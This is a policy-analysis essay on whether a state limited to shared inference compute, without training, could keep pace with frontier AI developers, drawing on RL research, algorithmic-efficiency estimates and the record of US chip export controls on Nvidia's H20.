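Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models with 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, drawn from mathematics, programming and questions about images. They measured coverage, also called pass@k, which is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model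 was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 60 problems in a set of 100, and no chance of solving the other 40. Reinforcement learning raises its chance to 80% on 45 of those 60, but stops it from using the approaches that occasionally solved the remaining 15. On the first attempt, the base model solves 3 problems on average and the trained model solves 36. The base model overtakes the trained one by about the 28th attempt, and after 100 attempts it has solved nearly all of its 60 problems, while the trained model has solved only 45.

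In a single training run, Yue and colleagues found that first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage with 256 attempts fell. They also checked whether the base models were just guessing. Among the school-level problems that a base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 of 25 had at least one right answer with sound reasoning. Among harder competition problems, the figure was 5 of 6, a very small sample.

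Yue and colleagues then trained one base model with six different reinforcement-learning algorithms. On held-out problems, the base model's success rate over 256 attempts was about 43 percentage points higher than each trained version's success rate on its first attempt. A recipient can therefore use inference compute to replace some of what this training provides, and perhaps a lot of it, but only if it has a strict checker. They chose pass@k to find the limits of what a model can do, not to measure practical use.

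The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that they stopped training too early. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on a wider mix of tasks. The trained model beat its starting model even when both had many attempts at each problem, and it solved some problems on which the starting model had failed every time. The improvement was largest where the starting model was weakest. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training that presents problems in a planned order. Yue and colleagues had left open whether longer training would change their result. They had also found that training does add something when a small model learns from the written reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, which raised the small model's coverage at every number of attempts.

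Both sides count successes in a limited number of attempts, which cannot show that a model is unable to do a task. A model that fails 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%. The claims that the base model could never do a task and that the trained model has lost the ability to do it are therefore both guesses about what would happen with more attempts.

For long tasks, the dispute hardly matters. Suppose that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at steps it could already perform, raising its success rate per step from 95% to 99%. On a task with 1,000 steps and no way to correct mistakes, the trained model succeeds about once in 23,000 runs, and the untrained one about once in 2 × 10^22. The untrained model technically has the ability, but in practice nobody could buy enough attempts to see it. The experiments of Yue and colleagues used single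 answers of at most 16,384 tokens for most of their models, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for days.

DeepSeek's procedure for V3.2 suggests how inference and training can work together. The company generated thousands of practice tasks for agents and kept only those that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. Inference produced rare successes, which training then made common, much as in AlphaGo Zero.

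### Is reinforcement learning a poor use of compute?

Ord thinks that reinforcement learning is very inefficient. If he is right, a recipient banned from doing it would lose less. In pre-training, a model learns something from every token it tries to predict. In reinforcement learning, it may write tens of thousands of tokens before its answer is graded, and a single pass or fail carries at most one bit of information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, 2025) estimates that reinforcement learning provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information per hour of training as pre-training. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares two curves that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model. Improving the score by a given amount took twice as many orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning compute as of inference compute, so a gain that required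 100 times the inference compute would require 10,000 times the training compute.

Some bits of training feedback may be more useful than others. Finding out whether a program works, for example, may teach a coding agent more than thousands of guesses at the next word of a web page. Developers have also found ways to get more information out of each attempt. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to learn from all of them. The single model compares its prediction with a specialist's at every token, so it gets feedback throughout an attempt instead of only at the end.

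Reinforcement learning has also produced good results despite its inefficiency. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning budget for V3.2 was more than 10% of its pre-training budget, and the model improved steadily as the reinforcement learning budget grew. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which predict text about equally well but have capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

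It is hard to say how much of such a gain comes from the training and how much from the longer reasoning that the training makes possible. Epoch AI points out that developers increased reinforcement learning and inference compute and introduced reasoning tokens within the same few months, when progress also sped up. It found no such acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to write working code, without tools. Developers had not focused reinforcement learning on tasks like these, which may explain the result, but the model also had little opportunity to use extra inference.

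Ord's comparison also leaves out that a developer can train a model once and then use it for any number of tasks. Suppose that reinforcement learning takes a tenth of V4-Pro's pre-training compute, or about 10^24 FLOP, and reduces the attempts needed per task from ten to one, at 20,000 tokens each. It then saves about 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP per task, so the total saving exceeds the training compute after about 55 million tasks. A weapons programme with a hundred important problems would use less compute by making the extra attempts. A country that wants AI throughout its economy would pass 55 million tasks quickly, and a ban on training would then make it use more compute on every further task than it would have saved by not training.

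### Fewer tokens and longer runs

DeepSeek also admitted that V3.2 needs more tokens than Gemini 3.0 Pro to produce work of the same quality. The company had trained an experimental version, Speciale, with a weaker penalty for long answers. DeepSeek's tests include K2 Thinking, an earlier Kimi model. The table gives each model's score and average output tokens per problem.

| Test | Gemini 3.0 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Kimi K2 Thinking |
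|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2025 | 97.5% (16,000) | 99.2% (27,000) | 89.4% (31,000) |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 2708 (22,000) | 2701 (77,000) | not given |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.9% (8,000) | 85.7% (16,000) | 84.5% (12,000) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.7% (15,000) | 30.6% (35,000) | 23.9% (24,000) |

In contests, Speciale kept up with Gemini by writing up to three and a half times as many tokens. A recipient of shared compute could generate those extra tokens, so the only gap here is in how much compute each model uses. On the two tests that depend more on knowledge, Speciale wrote at least twice as many tokens and still scored six or seven points lower. It also needed additional training before it could make use of longer reasoning, so a recipient could not have expected the same result from asking the standard V3.2 to think for longer.

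The limitations section of *DeepSeek-V4* discusses a complicated design and poorly understood tricks for keeping training stable, but has no equivalent admission about tokens. Elsewhere, the paper reports that V4-Pro still trails Gemini 3.1 Pro on knowledge and is roughly three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, V4-Pro gets more out of each token than V3.2 did. With a million tokens of context, it also does only 27% as much computation per token as V3.2, and Flash does 10%. These savings come with the new weights, so a recipient that had to stay with V3.2 would get much less work out of the same compute allotment.

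V3.2 also had a weakness in long runs with tools. It often checked its work repeatedly until it had filled the 128,000 tokens of text it can take in at once, and then failed the task. Part of this problem is easy to fix without training. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require many web searches, more than 20% of runs exceeded the limit, and a scaffold that managed the accumulated text raised the score from 51.4% to 67.6%. The scaffold makes room for more work, but recognizing when to stop checking still depends on the model.

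The V4 results suggest that the value of extra tokens depends heavily on the type of long task. Moving from the second-longest reasoning setting to the longest raised Flash's BrowseComp score from 53.5% to 73.2%, while Pro, which was already above 80%, gained only 3 points. On the command-line tasks, the same change raised Flash's score by 0.3 points and Pro's by 4.6, and Flash at its longest setting still scored lower than Pro did without reasoning. Extra tokens seem to have stopped helping the smaller model on these tasks.

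### What OpenAI's record of prediction loss shows

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for how well its base models since GPT-3.5 predict text. The figures are relevant because pre-training is the part of training that a recipient is least able to do for itself.

The measure is called pre-training loss, or log-perplexity. A base model reads a text that it has not seen before and gives a probability for each token before seeing it. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

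loss = −(1/T) × [ln P(token 1) + ln P(token 2) + … + ln P(token T)].

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss on code from OpenAI's own software of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. These losses mean that the models typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%.

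Those small differences in loss compound over a long text. On a file of 1,000 tokens, the model with a loss of 0.76 is about 10^65 times as likely as GPT-4 to produce exactly that file. This ratio greatly exaggerates the difference in ability, because many other files would work as well. Letting the model reason first does not lower its loss either, according to the same summary of OpenAI's post.

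In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI's base models improve as much in six months as they did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A recipient whose base model dates from 2025 would be falling behind much faster than a recipient with an equally old model would have been a year or two earlier.

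There are several reasons to be cautious about the bend in the curve. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw thinks that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then caught up all at once, which would make the seven-fold acceleration a one-off. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and an uncorrected record would hide some of the earlier progress. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. The blog doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that the test text is small. The record also plots loss against time, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute, to show how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

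Even an accurate loss figure is a poor guide to what a finished model can do. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are routine, so a model could become much better at the few that determine whether a proof works without moving the average much. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but stresses that it leaves out everything reinforcement learning adds.

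GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 but predicts text hardly any better. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Progress in open-weight models is split more evenly between pretraining and these later gains. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared models whose base models have the same loss and found that their scores on a general capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%). Ivanov is not sure that the result carries over to closed models.

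A ban that covered only new base models would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. The MIRI draft treaty also limits later training. For a model that took as much compute to train as DeepSeek-R1, an amount of reinforcement learning proportional to V3.2's would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, four times the draft's limit on further training of an existing model. A recipient could still use open-weight models that had undergone reinforcement learning before the agreement, but it could not repeat that training on the same scale.

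## Do cheaper algorithms close the gap without large-scale training?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, through better model designs, training methods and data. This algorithmic progress lowers the training compute needed to build a model of a given ability, so a training limit fixed in FLOP permits stronger models every year. It also lowers the compute needed to run such a model, so a fixed allotment of inference compute accomplishes more. A recipient allowed to train below a limit, as under the MIRI draft treaty, can benefit from both. A recipient barred from all training has to rely on more efficient inference and on models that others train and release.

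### Old capabilities for the laggard, new ones for the leader

The leader can use the same improvements that make training cheaper for a laggard, so cheaper training doesn't automatically narrow the gap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model in which a developer's performance depends on how much it spends on training compute, how much computation a dollar buys, and how well its algorithms turn computation into performance. Improvements in the last two make any given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). An image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017, for instance, cost $5 in 2021. The same improvements also let every developer get more performance from a fixed budget (the performance effect), so the biggest spender reaches each new capability first and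 the others follow later.

Suppose algorithms become six times as efficient every year. The supplier trains each new model with 10^26 FLOP and the recipient with 10^24, the most the MIRI draft allows. The table shows how much compute each would need to match those results with today's algorithms.

| Years from now | Recipient, in today's FLOP | Supplier, in today's FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^26 |
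| 1 | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^28 |
| 4 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^29 |

The recipient matches the supplier's present model after about 2.6 years and stays 2.6 years behind. The supplier could reach a dangerous capability that would take 10^27 FLOP today after 1.3 years, and the recipient could reach it after 3.9. From then on, both have that capability within reach, even though the recipient still lags. If the supplier also quadrupled its training compute every year, the lag would grow by about five months a year, but the recipient would still reach the dangerous capability after 3.9 years.

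This example assumes that both sides learn of every improvement. Pilz and colleagues start with the same assumption but later relax it, because leading companies increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy lengthens the lag, while releasing a model's weights can eliminate it immediately. The lag also shrinks where better performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader has little room to improve on that task and others catch up.

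Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders use their head start to build defences, for example by finding security flaws before weaker models can. A leader could also run more models than an attacker can, even when its models are no longer much better. A supplier that shares inference compute gives up part of this advantage in quantity.

### How fast training gets cheaper

The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale on which GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They then assumed that

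C = k ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, and b reflects the quality of its algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in the same family share a training recipe. On average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the training compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

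By the same estimate, frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year, and would have risen by about 0.3 a year if training compute had not grown. The hundredfold difference in the example above corresponds to 0.77 on this scale, roughly three quarters of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because of uncertainty in k. The first two Llama families imply rates of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold, and the full range runs from no progress to 50-fold. At 50-fold, the recipient in the example would be 1.2 years behind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an older estimate of about 3-fold, which would put the recipient 4.2 years behind.

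Part of the sixfold rate also comes from extra inference compute rather than cheaper training. Ho and colleagues count any rise in benchmark scores that training compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress, and every model that advanced the frontier in their data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models raised scores on GPQA and two mathematics tests about as much as ten times the training compute would have. Sixfold a year compounds to about 88-fold over two and a half years, roughly the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If a factor of ten came from reasoning, the rest amounts to only about 2.4-fold a year. This correction is crude, but some correction is necessary because the exchange rate between training and inference compute already includes the benefit of longer reasoning. Counting that benefit again as cheaper training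 would overstate the recipient's capability.

But the data stop in 2025, before OpenAI's prediction loss began to fall much faster, so the rate may have risen since.

### How much more the same allotment buys

Estimates of how quickly inference gets cheaper are higher still, and they vary even more. Ruiloba Portilla set several score thresholds on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and tracked the cost of running those benchmarks on the cheapest model above each threshold. The median fall was 73-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to the more precisely measured trends is 32,000-fold, mostly because of one trend that starts with OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, which was extremely expensive to run. Without that trend, the average is 27-fold. Epoch AI's figures, which Ruiloba Portilla also cites, range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year,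 with a median of 50-fold.

If inference prices fall 73-fold a year, a recipient that needs 100 times the supplier's compute for the same work would pay the supplier's original price after 13 months. The supplier's price would have fallen by the same factor, so the recipient would still pay 100 times as much. But the recipient may be able to afford a task that was too expensive a year earlier, which is enough to close a threshold gap.

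A recipient can expect the price of reaching a given score to keep falling only if it keeps getting new models. The cheapest model that reaches a given score this year is usually a different one from last year's, and somebody had to train it. Ruiloba Portilla found that models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, but a recipient cannot shrink finished weights in this way. Prices also reflect changes in sellers' profit margins, which don't affect how much work a given chip can do.

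If the recipient had to keep using the weights it had on the day of the agreement, it would gain only from better chips and better software for running models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, making up a hundredfold cost disadvantage would take more than 17 years, and a recipient allotted a fixed number of chips wouldn't gain even that. Better software would help sooner, though the price trends don't show by how much.

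The effect of falling inference costs depends mainly on whether anybody continues to train efficient models and release their weights. A ban on training that applies only to the recipient would still let it use models that others train and release. The MIRI draft also applies to suppliers and would stop most of these models from being trained, although small models below the limit could still improve.

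### Do the gains appear only at large scale?

The example of the two developers also assumed that a better algorithm helps a small training run as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Together, the improvements they tested increased efficiency only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test still left the total below 100-fold.

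Most of the missing progress seems to come from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which matters more in larger runs. Language models were usually LSTMs, which read text one token at a time, until about 2017, when transformers, which process many tokens at once, replaced them. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at several sizes, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest standard of prediction and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, the advantage is 352-fold. Dividing compute better between model size and training data also helps more in larger runs. Including this and smaller improvements, they can account for a total gain of 3,360-fold at the 2023 scale, compared with perhaps 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP.

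If this pattern holds, developers with a lot of compute gain more from new algorithms than those with little, and a recipient restricted to small training runs may benefit little from a method that greatly improved the supplier's models. Gundlach and colleagues also note that a method whose advantage appears only at scale is hard to recognise in a small experiment. It might even look worse than the method it should replace.

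This evidence is weaker, however, for a recipient under the MIRI draft's limits. The recipient already has transformers, and the improvements to them that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped small and large models about equally. The 10^24 FLOP limit is also nearly 80 times the scale at which they estimate a 3,360-fold gain, so training up to the limit would capture the historical benefits. The important question is whether future methods will help mainly above 10^24 FLOP. Their largest model had 29 million weights, so even the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. They also didn't test reinforcement learning.

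*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the study behind the 22,000-fold estimate, had looked for the same pattern in historical data and found it negligible. Allowing the benefits of better algorithms to grow with scale hardly improved the fit to the data. But the newest models in such data also tend to be the largest, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of more compute. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments avoid that problem, though only for small models.

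*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme case to show how training compute could limit the value of a better algorithm. Let capability be

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With A = 100 and T = 10, C is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, while raising T to 100 increases C a hundredfold. In such a world, a recipient could have the supplier's best algorithms and gain nothing from them. The same paper offers another explanation for the pattern, however. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. A recipient under a permanent limit would have reason to look for methods that suit small runs, and nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

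*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier. Its results don't change if better algorithms help large training runs more than small ones in the way that Gundlach and colleagues describe. Secrecy could matter more, because catching up could slow substantially if leading companies keep their methods secret. In this model, though, catching up never stops while some progress is shared.

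### A smaller final run and a larger research budget

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Outside estimates had typically been too high. The 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

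This weakens an agreement that relies on limiting the size of training runs. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit is less than a factor of 100 below the frontier, and the algorithms in the earlier example make up a factor of 100 in 2.6 years. backslashN worries particularly about Plan A, a proposal that would let developers publish better algorithms on the grounds that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If much smaller clusters are enough, publication would help people whom nobody is monitoring. Since June, Anthropic has recommended regulating models from 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

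But in the same statement, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports the other side. Developers also need compute before the final training run to test model designs, data mixtures and reinforcement-learning methods, and most of these attempts fail. If better algorithms drive progress and experiments produce better algorithms, withholding compute for experiments slows a recipient down even when the final run would be small enough to be legal.

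Larsen and Dean (2026) rely on the same reasoning in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which proposes slowing the leading companies by moving compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. In their hypothetical example of a company's disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to customers. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. The cap would put the leader in a milder version of the recipient's position, with plenty of compute for running models but little for developing them. A recipient with no compute for experiments should be slowed much more in its own research, though it could still benefit from what others publish.

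Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a research lead of a few months. One reason is that a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel. Under inference-only sharing, the recipient can run the AI researchers but not the training experiments they would normally do.

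### Could AI agents do the research on inference compute?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised Claude's research. The agents ran on inference compute, which a recipient would also have, but they worked in a company with enormous clusters for testing their ideas.

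Outsiders can't easily judge how much faster this makes progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, mainly to withhold information that could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions suggest that Anthropic regards its research methods as valuable secrets, which a recipient would have to rediscover.

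*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most useful test for a recipient's situation because it separates choosing experiments from running them. One model, the researcher, proposes experiments on problems such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, then interprets the results. A fixed coding agent writes the code and runs it on a single H100. Each project gets 40 hours on the H100, but the researcher may generate unlimited tokens within five days. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same eight tasks under the same limits, and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task.

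Claude Opus 5.5 did best, matching the experts' results with 2.3 times less chip time (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost per project. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months.

These figures are multipliers on compute for experiments. A researcher who is 2.3 times as efficient gets 2.3 times as much out of each hour of chip time, but can't run experiments without any chip time. If supplier and recipient have equally good AI researchers, the side with 1,000 times the compute for experiments still has a thousandfold advantage.

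Inference compute can replace some experiments by letting the researcher think more carefully about each one. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by making Claude Opus 5.0 generate at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. The model became 1.38 times as efficient, at 53% higher total cost, though the range of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no improvement. It wrote down numerical predictions in advance, set criteria for abandoning a failing experiment and read more of the literature. This helps when experiments are scarce, but the gain is small compared with the difference between a recipient's and a supplier's research budgets.

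A model that could predict every result would not need to run experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between simply repeating the previous score and the best prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030. But the models were given the scores of at least two earlier experiments from the same project, and predicting the next result from experiments someone has already run is easier than judging an untried idea.

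Small experiments may still be possible, depending on the agreement. Forty hours on an H100 at full speed is about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, far below the 10^22 that the MIRI draft lets anyone use for training without asking permission. The 16 H100s that an owner may keep undeclared could run about 3,500 such projects a year, so only the draft's restrictions on research could prevent them. An agreement that shared compute strictly for inference, and left the recipient with no other chips, would rule these experiments out.

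Success in small experiments might not carry over to larger models. TasteVal gives its researchers fast, reliable scores and problems that fit on one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method in four tasks, the efficiency of both models tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. They also had a model classify 540 submissions that AI researchers had picked as their best, and none contained a major component missing from the existing literature. The human experts didn't produce one either, so the tasks may not require radically new ideas. But to overcome a hundredfold disadvantage in training compute, a recipient probably needs more than well-chosen combinations of known methods.

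Tests of research ideas alone are not encouraging. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature available in 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the field's broad directions but matched its concrete approaches much less well. The benchmark rewards agreement with what researchers did, so it could mark down a good idea that nobody had tried. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers the question in its title with an early "No".

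A recipient limited to small training runs may also miss algorithms that help more at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A team limited to the smaller runs might not notice the improvement, or might dismiss it as noise. Davidson thinks such algorithms would do little to slow a leading company, because it probably compares new algorithms with others from a few months earlier, at a similar scale. A recipient whose experiments are 100,000 times smaller than the supplier's training runs cannot compare algorithms at the supplier's scale.

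Experiments on how to use existing models, by contrast, run on inference compute. Agents can try new scaffolds, write stricter checkers and improve the software that runs the model, and measure the results immediately. Jaffe and Sherburn reduced the cost of their AI researchers about fivefold, without affecting performance, by making a minor change that let the system reuse more of its earlier computation. A recipient could use its allotment to look for many such savings and apply them the same day. If its agents instead devised a better way to train models, it would need training compute to test the method, and more to build a model with it.

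## What does the record of chip export controls show?

No state has been subject to an inference-only arrangement. The nearest case is China, whose AI developers have had restricted access to advanced American chips since 2022. The comparison is loose because the United States limited which chips Chinese companies could buy but did not stop them from training. For a time, though, the best chip that Nvidia could legally sell in China was slow at training but fast at inference. In 2025, people in Washington argued about whether test-time scaling had made that chip dangerous.

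### A chip that was weak at training

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on October 7, 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, chipmaking and supercomputers, and BIS added to them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia designed chips that fell just outside the limits. The H800, a slightly modified H100, was on sale in China for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it, and the H20 remained available after that. According to *The H20 Problem*, an April 2025 paper from the think tank Institute for Progress, DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on these two chips, which Chinese companies could buy legally.

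When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each new token, so the speed of the memory sets the pace. In training, the chip processes many tokens each time it reads the weights, and the speed of its arithmetic matters more. The H20 combines slow arithmetic with fast memory. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the processing power of Nvidia's H200 at more than six times the H20's, and the H100 does arithmetic about as fast as the H200. Yet the Institute for Progress rates the H20 as 20% faster than the H100 at inference. (A busy data centre that answers many users at once also processes many tokens per reading, so the H20's advantage is probably smaller there.)

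A company can train models on chips with slow arithmetic if it has enough of them. In early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. Colossus, the cluster of the American company xAI, then had about 200,000 chips. If an H20 does a sixth of an H100's arithmetic, the order was equivalent to about 217,000 H100s for training, or roughly one Colossus. Using the Institute for Progress's figure of a 20% advantage over the H100 in inference, it was equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s for inference, or nearly eight Colossuses. At full speed, all those H20s could do 10^26 FLOP in under a week, though the buyers would have had to spread them over many sites.

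Tencent seems to have trained on H20s already. The Institute for Progress infers from Tencent's own reports that the company may have used them for a large model called Hunyuan-Large. A separate rule forbids using such chips in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size, which the institute estimates at about 2,700 H20s. Tencent would have needed at least four months to train the model on a cluster below that size.

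### The argument of 2025

Opponents of the sales thought the controls limited the wrong property. The government wrote them when most progress came from pre-training, so it limited arithmetic speed. In December 2024 it also barred exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that makes the H20 good at inference. But it still allowed exports of the H20, which contains that memory, as two senators complained in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. The Institute for Progress wanted BIS to limit memory bandwidth too. Shortly after the institute published its paper, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told the company its H20 exports violated the supercomputer rule, and the sales stopped.

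In July 2025 the Trump administration let sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China resume. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, called the H20 a "heavily deprecated chip" and said the United States was not selling its state of the art, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason, saying the sales were part of negotiations with Beijing over shipments of rare earth minerals, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025). Neither remark concerns test-time scaling. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang argues more broadly that tighter controls push China towards making its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

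John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, replied to Lutnick in a letter on July 18 that comparing the H20 with better American chips was "the wrong comparison". He thought the government should compare it with the chips Chinese companies could get at home in large numbers. He therefore proposed a floating limit, set slightly above what Chinese chipmakers could currently produce. A Commerce official had estimated that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, and the Institute for Progress expected Huawei's newest chip to reach around 60% of an H100's inference performance.

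Ten days later, twenty people with backgrounds in national security policy sent Lutnick a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025). The signers included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress. They called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities" and attributed the latest reasoning models' large gains to inference. They expected the Chinese military to use the chips to run autonomous weapons and surveillance systems. They argued that because Nvidia could not make enough chips for everybody, each H20 took up production capacity that American buyers needed.

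A further argument, in ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, is that the shift towards inference made China's existing chips more useful. They are scattered over many separate facilities, which was a handicap when progress depended on huge training runs, but inference can be split among sites much more easily.

Sacks was right about the H20 as a training chip, but for inference it was better than the H100, which Chinese companies were not allowed to buy. Moolenaar's comparison is also more relevant to a sharing arrangement, because an allotment helps a recipient only as much as it increases the computing power they would otherwise have.

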